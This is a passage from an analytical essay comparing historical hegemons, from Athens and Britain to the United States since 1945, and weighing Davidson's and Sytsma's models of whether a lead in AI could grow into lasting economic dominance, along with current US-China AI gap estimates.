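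Results also depend on which years are counted as hegemonic. Edward Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, compared world trade with the distribution of power between 1850 and 1965. He used both Gilpin's dates, which count Britain as hegemon until 1914, and those of the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, which stop at 1873. He also measured the concentration of power with an index that would be 0 if all the major powers were equal and 1 if one held all the power. Every factor in his main model was statistically significant together in only one version. That version used Gilpin's dates and measured trade three years later.

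Using the index, Mansfield found that trade tended to be high when power was either fairly even or very concentrated, and lower in between. If this held for AI, a country that was ahead without being dominant might be worse for trade than either a clear leader or none. But Mansfield had only four observations from after the Second World War, so this result is suggestive at best.

The largest recent study, *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025), uses about 77,000 treaties from 1800 to 2020 to measure how closely countries had aligned their policies. After adjusting for population and exports, a hegemon's share of the world's new treaties in a decade was 5 to 8 percentage points higher than other countries'. Pairs of countries with more treaties also traded more. The basic estimate implies that a country that signed 47 treaties with the United States over twenty years,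 rather than 26, would trade about 16 percent more with it. The figure is about 6 percent in a stricter version that compares each pair of countries with itself over time.

Broner and colleagues warn that these are correlations, since countries that trade a lot have more reason to sign treaties. Their test also doesn't show that the world signs more treaties when it has a hegemon, because it measures each country's share of new treaties, and shares always add up to 100 percent. It shows only that hegemons sign more than other countries do. One version of the test counts any country with more than 10 percent of global power as a hegemon, so there can be several at once.

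In their theoretical model, a large enough leader doesn't need to threaten anyone, because other countries adopt its policies to keep trading with it and with each other. The average country gains, but those whose preferences differ most from the leader's lose the most, and they may adopt its policies anyway because everyone else has.

### What a future leader might not need

Athens lost much of its fleet in Sicily in 413 BC. Within a year some of its most important allies had revolted, and Persia soon began paying for Spartan ships. Athens surrendered in 404 BC. In the 370s it founded a second league as protection against Sparta. It promised in a stone inscription that it would collect no tribute and station no garrisons, that Athenians would own no land in allied territory, and that the allies would have their own council. Athens offered these limits when it was weak and needed allies.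 It was soon collecting money again under another name, and several of the strongest members broke away in 357 BC.

Nineteenth-century Britain depended less on allies than Athens did, but it needed foreign customers, and by 1914 it imported about four-fifths of its wheat. It also had to consider what France, Russia or the United States would do. These pressures seem to explain its restraint toward strong countries better than its constitution does, because the same constitution permitted its attacks on China and Brazil.

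Athens and Britain suggest that elections and courts at home protect foreigners only when enough citizens take up their cause. The two cases can't show how a constitutional state would behave if a large lead in AI meant it no longer needed other people, because neither state was ever in that position. An Athenian warship needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens with votes, and the allies' silver helped pay them. A state with autonomous ships and factories might not need the rowers or the silver.

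## The United States as leader since 1945

The United States became the only country with atomic bombs in the summer of 1945 and remained so for four years. This is the closest precedent for one state holding a decisive technology that its rivals lack. American officials considered giving up the monopoly, and some considered using it to stop anyone else from getting the bomb, but they did neither.

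### The offer to give up the bomb

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a panel of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, a public administrator, chaired the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of its ideas. The panel thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still do research and run power stations on fuel from the authority.

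The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that each major power would have some on its own soil if the scheme collapsed. The plan relied on "denatured" fuel that nobody could easily turn into a weapon, but such fuel later proved impossible to make. The plan also didn't settle what would happen to existing bombs. In the foreword to the State Department's *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the secretary of state presented the plan only as "a place to begin".

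President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch made the plan tougher; he wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The United States would give up its bombs last and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

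If the Baruch Plan had stalled after its first stage, the Soviet Union would already have revealed where its mines and laboratories were, giving the United States a list of potential targets, while the United States would have kept all its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

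Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had no chance of being adopted.

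By then, neither government was trying very hard to agree on international control of atomic weapons. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he believed Stalin would never have given it up. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Many American officials thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

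Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the talks, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like preparation for an attack. They suggest that a bargain would have been easier if the two countries had been roughly equal in power. Their view weakens the case for Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to win the AI race first and bargain with rivals afterwards. The Baruch Plan was a similar offer, and the Soviet Union, then the weaker side, chose to catch up instead. Aschenbrenner could answer that Stalin had a realistic hope of catching up, and that a rival with no such hope might accept.

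### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

The simplest explanation is that the United States had very few bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly years, gives the stockpile as 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and the available crews would have needed 25 days to prepare all 50. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan, made when the stockpile held nine bombs, that called for dropping 196 on 20 Soviet cities. The planners didn't know how many bombs there were because the number was so closely guarded.

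The Soviet Union could also have taken revenge on Western Europe. It had about 175 divisions, and the British estimated in 1949 that the Western allies could muster about ten. Some American analysts thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in as little as two months.

The American nuclear monopoly was more useful for resisting Soviet pressure than for winning concessions. In August 1945 Truman refused Stalin an occupation zone in Japan, and Stalin dropped the request. When Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin in 1948, the Western powers supplied the city by air, and the Soviet Union eventually lifted the blockade rather than escalate. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of American bombs, though it concedes that there is little direct evidence from Soviet decisions during the blockade. The bomb did not get Soviet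 troops out of Eastern Europe. Truman's secretary of state, James Byrnes, had taken a hard line but turned to cooperation in late 1945, after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations.

Moral and political objections also played a part. Talk of attacking the Soviet Union first was common in the late 1940s, but as the military historian Gentile notes, it went against an American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic. According to *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, Americans thought of the bomb as a weapon for aggressors, at odds with their constitutional and military traditions, but also valued it as a cheap way to keep order while nobody else had one.

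*Hiroshima and the origins of the nuclear taboo* (Tannenwald, 2009) argues that by the Korean War in 1950 there were strong inhibitions against using atomic weapons, and that deterrence cannot explain them. Tannenwald traces them partly to Truman's own qualms and to his treatment of the bomb as different from other weapons. For example, he kept the stockpile out of military hands in peacetime. But *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) shows that the later taboo grew partly against the American government's wishes. Protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons pushed for a ban on their use, which the American government resisted because it wanted to keep the option of using them.

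The shortage of bombs seems enough to explain American restraint until about 1948. By the Korean War, the United States had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful, so moral objections probably mattered more. But the generals also wanted to save bombs for a war in Europe, and allies such as Britain were alarmed at the idea of using them in Asia. We can't tell from the evidence how much each of these causes contributed. The answer matters a lot for AI because a state could copy its best systems far faster than the United States could build bombs in 1947. If shortage was the main restraint on the United States, a state leading in AI would not be restrained in the same way for long.

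### An economic order with a veto

The United States had more success leading the world economy. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. They created the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. They also agreed to fix exchange rates against the dollar, and the United States promised to sell gold to other governments at 35 dollars an ounce.

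The United States wrote most of the Bretton Woods rules, and they suited its interests. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, had earlier proposed a system that would charge countries for running large trade surpluses. The United States, which then had the largest surplus in the world, rejected the idea. Such a charge might have helped it eighty years later, when American officials blamed other countries' surpluses for the loss of American factories.

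Votes in the IMF depend mainly on how much each member pays in. The United States has about 16.5 percent, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so they can't pass without American agreement. Members raised the threshold for amending the fund's rules from 80 to 85 percent in 1978, as the American share was falling to the point where the United States would have lost its veto. In 2010 members agreed to give China and other growing economies more votes, but Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. The need for congressional approval stopped the American government from keeping a promise to other countries for five years, although domestic checks on a leader are supposed to protect other countries from its government.

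The Marshall Plan was more generous. Between 1948 and 1952, the United States gave Western Europe about 13.3 billion dollars, roughly nine-tenths of it as grants. This averaged a little over 1 percent of American output a year, compared with the roughly 0.2 percent of national income that the United States spent on foreign aid in 2024. Eichengreen and DeLong argued in a 1991 paper that the money was too small to explain Europe's recovery directly, since it came to less than 3 percent of the recipients' income. They thought it helped more by getting governments to free prices, balance budgets and open trade.

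The American government gained a good deal too. Europeans spent most of the money on American goods, and Congress required American ships to carry at least half of the cargo. The aid strengthened countries that might otherwise have turned communist, and it gave Washington a way to put pressure on the governments that received it. In December 1948 the United States suspended aid meant for the Dutch East Indies after Dutch troops attacked the new Indonesian republic. A year later the Netherlands accepted Indonesian independence.

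The dollar was an even more flexible instrument. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States refused to help support the pound until Britain agreed to leave. In the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks so that their countries' banks wouldn't run out of them, which nobody had done in 1931. These loans exceeded 580 billion dollars at their peak. This came close to Charles Kindleberger's ideal of a stabilising leader, but the Federal Reserve chose which central banks could borrow, and it turned down Iceland's.

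### Changing the rules in 1971

By the summer of 1971 the United States had only about 10 billion dollars' worth of gold at the official price, and foreign governments held well over twice that in dollars. If governments holding 30 billion dollars had all asked for gold, it would have run out before the last of them received any. Every government therefore had a reason to ask early, as depositors do when a bank is short of cash.

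On 15 August President Nixon announced on television that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. He also imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports, partly to force other countries to raise the value of their currencies. He did not consult the allies first. John Connally, his treasury secretary, later told a group of European officials that the dollar was "our currency, but your problem".

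In December 1971 ten rich countries agreed to raise the official price of gold to 38 dollars an ounce, so every dollar a government held was now worth about 8 percent less gold. The losses were largest for the governments that had cooperated most with the United States. West Germany had promised in 1967 not to ask for gold, partly to keep American troops on its soil, while France had spent years converting its dollars into gold. By 1973 the main currencies were floating.

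The old rules were probably unsustainable, and the new arrangement worked tolerably well. World trade kept growing, and the IMF survived. But the United States had written the old rules, and it abandoned them overnight when they began to hurt it, even though it was a democracy and the other governments were its allies.

### Protection and its price

The United States founded NATO with eleven other countries in 1949 and signed a security treaty with Japan in 1951. Membership was more voluntary than in the Delian League, where Athens besieged Naxos for trying to leave. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's joint command and told American forces to leave the country, which they did within about a year. France stayed in the alliance and kept its protection while paying less for it.

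In the mid-1970s the United States threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea unless the country gave up its plans for a nuclear weapon. That probably made nuclear war less likely, but it also kept South Korea dependent on the United States. In Latin America, American policy was often closer to empire. The CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, and in the 1980s the United States armed rebels in Nicaragua and rejected the International Court of Justice's ruling against it.

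The table compares the main goods that the United States has supplied since 1945.

| Good | Who paid | What the United States gained | Did the supply last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars exchangeable for gold | American gold reserve, then governments left holding dollars | Cheap borrowing, financial influence | Until 1971 |
| Emergency loans from the IMF | All members, by quota | A veto over major decisions | Yes |
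| Marshall Plan | American taxpayers | Export markets, stronger allies | Until 1952, roughly as planned |
| Protection of allies | Mostly American taxpayers, with allies' forces and bases | Influence, arms sales, fewer nuclear powers | Yes, but on harder terms since 2025 |
| HIV treatment | Mostly American taxpayers | Goodwill, slower spread of disease | Since 2003, with cuts since 2025 |

### Without a rival

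The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and for about two decades no country could balance American power. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush proposed a large programme to treat HIV in poor countries and made the case for confronting Iraq.

Congress approved the HIV programme, known as PEPFAR, with a plan to spend 15 billion dollars over five years. The programme has since spent more than 110 billion, and the State Department credits it with saving over 25 million lives. The estimate of lives saved comes from modelling what would have happened without the programme, so it depends on assumptions about how much other governments would have done.

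Studies of actual deaths give smaller but still very large effects. Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared adults in nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its work with adults in 18 others, before and after the program began. The odds of dying fell about 16 percent more in the PEPFAR countries, which implies roughly 740,000 deaths averted between 2004 and 2008. The health research group KFF later studied 90 recipient countries up to 2018 and found death rates about 20 percent lower than it would have expected from other poor and middle-income countries. Neither study was an experiment, and the recipients may have differed from the comparison countries in other ways, but effects this large are hard to explain away. The United States did not need to win these countries' loyalty against a rival, so PEPFAR is good evidence that a dominant state can be generous.

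In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq. Bush presented the war partly as a defence of international rules. He said that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction in defiance of the Security Council, and that the council would become irrelevant if nobody enforced its resolutions. But the council had not authorised the invasion, and France, Germany and Russia opposed it. American inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons.

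About 4,500 American soldiers died in the Iraq War. A 2013 survey by Amy Hagopian and colleagues estimated around half a million excess Iraqi deaths up to 2011, though its main estimate ranged from 48,000 to 751,000. By 2014 Congress had provided about $815 billion for the war, more than seven times what PEPFAR, the American program against HIV/AIDS abroad, cost over twenty years.

The American constitution worked as Britain's had under Palmerston. Both houses of Congress authorised the Iraq War in October 2002, and voters re-elected Bush in 2004. Allies could refuse to take part but couldn't stop the war. Turkey's parliament, for example, voted against letting American troops invade Iraq from its territory.

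The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 but did not attack North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty that January and was much closer to a nuclear bomb than Iraq was. North Korea could have shelled Seoul, the South Korean capital, in response. This supports the view that Soviet divisions had protected the Soviet Union in the 1940s. American restraint toward hostile states seems to have depended heavily on their ability to retaliate.

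### The record since 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. Both took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered the government to leave 66 more international bodies, including the United Nations' main climate treaty. The United States also leaves UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of December 2026. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to 4.2 billion dollars.

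The White House said that the WHO had mishandled the Covid pandemic and was too open to political influence, and that China paid far less than the United States despite having four times the population. The point about payment is a standard free-rider complaint and has some merit. But by withdrawing, the United States lost its say in how the organisation tracks new diseases, which will still cross its borders.

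The Trump administration cancelled 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and closed it in July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the agency had achieved little with its spending since the end of the Cold War. He noted that sub-Saharan African countries had received $165 billion since 1991 but voted with the United States on only 29 percent of important UN resolutions in 2023. By this standard, aid is payment for political support, and PEPFAR, the American HIV/AIDS programme, would count as a failure regardless of how many lives it saved.

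A study in The Lancet by Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued. The actual number will probably be lower, because some programmes survived and other funders may fill part of the gap. The administration asked for 3.8 billion dollars for global health programmes in 2026, and Congress approved about 9.4 billion. The United States pledged 4.6 billion dollars to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, down from 6 billion three years earlier. The State Department says it is still paying for essential medicines while recipient governments take over more of the cost. Some of those governments can afford to, but a sudden handover is dangerous for patients who need a pill every day.

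Trump also raised tariffs on nearly every country. By late 2025 Yale University's Budget Lab put the average American tariff at about 17 percent, the highest since the 1930s. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had mainly relied on did not authorise tariffs, and he used a different law to impose a temporary worldwide tariff of 10 percent.

In April 2025 Stephen Miran, then Trump's chief economic adviser, argued that the United States supplies the world with two public goods, military protection and the dollar, and that other countries should help pay for them. He said they could accept tariffs without retaliating, buy more American weapons, build factories in the United States, or send money to the Treasury. This is the kind of charge that Duncan Snidal thought a hegemon could impose. The United States would set the amount itself, and Miran says little about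 what it gains from the dollar's position. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5 percent of national output by 2035, far more than earlier presidents had persuaded them to commit.

The administration has also used or threatened force more freely. In January 2026 American troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges, which the administration called law enforcement. The same month Trump threatened eight European allies with tariffs unless Denmark sold Greenland, which he said the United States needed for its security. He dropped the threat within days. Kahler (2026) writes in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* that the United States has attacked Iran twice without support from the United Nations or its traditional allies. The administration says it had to stop Iran from getting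 nuclear weapons. Kahler sees American conduct, Russia's invasions of Ukraine and China's claims in the South China Sea as part of a wider erosion of the rule against taking territory. Russia's breach is by far the worst of these, but the United States did more than any other country to establish the rule.

In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, the administration said the days of the United States "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" were over. It also rejected global domination as a goal, though it still wants unchallenged dominance in AI. A government can evidently want a hegemon's power without wanting the work of leadership, and the American constitution does not require it to do that work.

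DeLong dates American hegemony from 1945 to 2020. Its end may be less clear-cut than that, since the dollar still makes up more than half of the world's currency reserves and the United States still has its veto at the IMF. In October 2025 the Treasury supported Argentina's currency with a $20 billion credit line, the kind of help Kindleberger wanted a leader to provide. But Trump said the United States would be less generous if Argentina's president, his ally Javier Milei, lost the coming elections.

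Other countries copied American tariffs in the 1930s, but so far they have not done so this time. Kahler finds that they have instead sped up trade agreements with one another, and that most of the disruption has been in trade between the United States and China. This gives some support to Robert Keohane's view that cooperation can survive without a hegemon. But the test has been short, and it has not included a worldwide banking panic in which other countries needed the United States to lend.

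## Whether an AI lead could become lasting economic dominance

American economic dominance shrank after the Second World War largely because other rich countries caught up. Japan and West Germany could adopt technology that Americans had already developed, which is easier than inventing it. If a lead in AI faded the same way, the leader might dominate for a decade or two and then need partners again. But Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that an AI lead could grow instead, and the economist Tobias Sytsma has built a model of when that would happen.

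### Why the larger economy might grow faster

Economies in recent history have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow at 3 percent a year and one starts out 50 percent larger than the other, it will still be 50 percent larger in a century.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that AGI could change this. A country can't quickly turn its savings into more workers today, but with AGI and capable robots it could. The new artificial workers would produce more output, which would pay for more of them, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

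Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its size. With k = 0.0005 and starting outputs of 30 and 20, the two countries develop like this:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 55 | 29 | 1.9 |
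| 60 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 66 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

Both countries are on the same growth path, and the smaller one is always 33 years behind. That delay matters little while growth is slow, but by year 60 the larger economy is growing at 15 percent a year. In a similar example from Davidson, a country with a 50 percent lead is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If output came to double every two years, those 14 years would be seven doublings, and the leader would be 128 times larger.

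The larger country's output also becomes infinite in year 67 under this equation, so the equation can't hold forever. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually, when technology reaches its limits. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the larger country never pulls away.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade with each other tend to grow together, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, their bloc would start about three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

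He thinks the United States might achieve this. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's, and an eightfold increase in that ratio would give the United States about 73 percent of world output. The same calculation gives China two-thirds. Britain is a weak precedent because its rise took four centuries, more than half of them before the industrial revolution. It also gained only 7 percent of world output, whereas the United States would have to gain almost half.

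A coalition could reach the threshold sooner. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent. Without Australia, the others would fall just short, though South Korea, which he doesn't count, has an economy of about the same size. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries would put the group's share well below half.

No country makes everything it needs, and the American chip industry depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Davidson imagines a case in which a complete break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 percent of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its earlier output in about 19 months. He thinks a leader might accept that loss, separate gradually to avoid it, or threaten a break to get better terms.

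The leader might lose more than the rest of the world, though. If its output fell to a third of its earlier level while everyone else's fell to two-thirds, its share of world output would drop from 60 percent to 43 percent, and the rest of the world could then outgrow it. Suppliers such as ASML therefore have bargaining power, at least until the leader can replace them.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection to his own argument. Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to work out an answer. Davidson thinks publishing the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also train on the answers of any model that a company sells access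 to, and they can buy a robot and take it apart.

Companies in the leading country would probably spread much of the technology themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by selling its services to, say, German manufacturers. American AI would show German workers how to build better robots, and those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run and might send customers to Chinese competitors.

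If progress were very fast, copying the leader's products might be too slow for other countries to catch up. Suppose it takes two years to take a product apart and learn to make it. If the leader were progressing a hundred times faster than today, the copy would be behind by the equivalent of two centuries of progress at today's pace. But other countries would probably also have AI, which could speed up the copying. Whether they could catch up would depend heavily on how good their AI is compared with the leader's while they are copying.

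Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to leave authoritarian countries behind by extending their existing controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same, as could a small group that had seized power in a coup and used obedient AI systems to control the economy.

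If Davidson is right, a state that became dominant would probably have spent years withholding its technology, because giving it away would have made dominance less likely. This is a problem for the hopeful view of a benevolent leader, since much of that view's appeal comes from everyone being able to use the leader's inventions. The leader could start sharing once nobody could catch up, but by then other countries would have less power to insist on it.

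### Later splits, companies and space

A coalition that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent that could endanger its own members. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, 51 of them can cut off the other 49, but 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a coalition together, and that a single country would be safer because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. The objection therefore seems to apply more to a coalition of democracies than to one leading state.

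A single company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its competitors. But it would have to build enormous amounts of machinery before another company matched its AI. In Davidson's example, a company with 1 trillion dollars' worth of machines has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's 400 trillion, so its stock of machines would have to double every month. He thinks this is unlikely, though he later called it more plausible than he had first thought.

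Davidson also argues that expansion into space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system would have far more energy than any country has today. If the leader had 90 percent of world output when industry in space became practical, it might take 90 percent of the solar system's resources and keep them, even after other countries caught up with it at the limits of technology. Davidson leaves open whether it could take more than that share, for instance by getting there first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, so a law-abiding leader might have to forgo some of this advantage.

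All of this leaves out war. Davidson deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop one country from pulling ahead.

### A model of when leads grow

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs, a leader and a follower. The title is his term for a regime in which economic feedback widens the leader's advantage instead of letting it fade. He tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in how much computing hardware they have. Once the leader's initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change like this:

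change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

Here β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much better AI increases use. The number λx is negative if the follower tends to catch up by copying. At −0.14, for example, half of the technology gap would disappear in about five years if nothing else affected it. Sytsma assumes that λz, the equivalent number for deployment, is always negative.

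When both of these numbers are negative, the lead grows if

βρ > λxλz.

For a lead to grow, learning and deployment have to reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up. If λx = −0.15 and λz = −0.2, their product is 0.03. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, βρ is only 0.02, so the lead fades. Doubling β raises βρ to 0.04, and even a small lead grows. In this model, then, a lead can reinforce itself without an intelligence explosion.

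A shortage of chips makes this harder, because the leader can't use more AI than its hardware can run. It has to turn extra income into extra hardware, and the condition becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ),

where μ measures how strongly extra income raises the growth of hardware, and λh how fast the hardware gap closes by itself. One of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios has β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, μ = 0.05, and all three gaps closing at 15 percent a year. With plentiful chips the comparison would be 0.08 against 0.0225, and the lead would run away. With scarce chips it is 0.01 against 0.015, and it doesn't.

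A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI directly speeds up the development of better AI. The lead then grows for all the values of the other parameters that Sytsma tries.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen numbers. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. Depending on these settings, the lead eventually disappeared in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, while in 39 to 62 percent the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. To reach that ratio from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years.

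In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead grew, though it made a hundredfold gap more common.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 runs reached that gap without it, nearly all of them because the leader reinvested its income in hardware.

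Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. The more effective response was denial, such as blocking the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies. Strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in 11.5 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and in 92.8 percent of the others, though the second figure comes from only about 80 runs. In the self-reinforcing cases, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early. But a follower can only withhold supplies that the follower controls, and at present the United States, which leads in AI, has the most power to restrict advanced chips.

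These percentages depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx, the number that matters most, from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Technology is self-reinforcing when λx is above zero, which is true of 62.5 percent of that range, so about that share of the runs had self-reinforcing technology before the simulation began. The top of the range also comes from guesses, for example that half of all software progress matters for the quality of a country's AI and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only about a quarter of the runs would have been self-reinforcing.

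A hundredfold gap was much more common in runs with self-reinforcing technology. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had it, and 1,942 of those (about 78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (about 5 percent). Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing technology a 20 percent chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 percent, rather than the 50 percent found across all runs.

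The model's other assumptions are also quite hard to accept. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and does what its owners intend. The two blocs don't explicitly trade, so the follower can't gain by buying the leader's products. Copying also doesn't get easier as the gap widens, although a country that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma says that if copying did get easier, a lead that would otherwise grow without limit would settle at a very large but finite size. The model is useful for identifying which numbers matter, but it can't be used to estimate them.

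### How large the lead is now

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests adding about two months to this gap, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

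The gap looks much smaller in some other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent in Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best American model scored 65 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28 percent lower. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which accounts for some of the difference.

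Percentages like these depend heavily on which tests are used. If two models both answer nearly every question correctly, their scores will be close even if one is much better at harder work. The delay in months is more useful here because Davidson's argument depends on how far behind the follower is in time.

Price matters too. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests, according to Moonshot figures reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), so the description of K3 in El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model is generous. But when both models built the same online coffee shop, K3 cost $11.91 and Fable 5 cost $48.99. El Financiero also reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. In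 Sytsma's terms, China could close the deployment gap while still behind in technology, and then learn from that use.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A country with no AI companies of its own can therefore use AI that is a few months behind the best, provided it has the computers to run it. At present, this diffusion would make it very hard for any single state to leave the rest of the world behind.

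### Whether the leader can stop the copying

Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones with far less computing power. ChinaTalk reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs. That alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese labs recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. The evidence for this last estimate is scarce.

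ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Besides distillation, they can use methods that American labs have already tested, and buy training data a few months later at a much lower price. This would explain why the American lead has been small but persistent. The Chinese labs can keep up with less effort by following, but they would have to give up these advantages to overtake.

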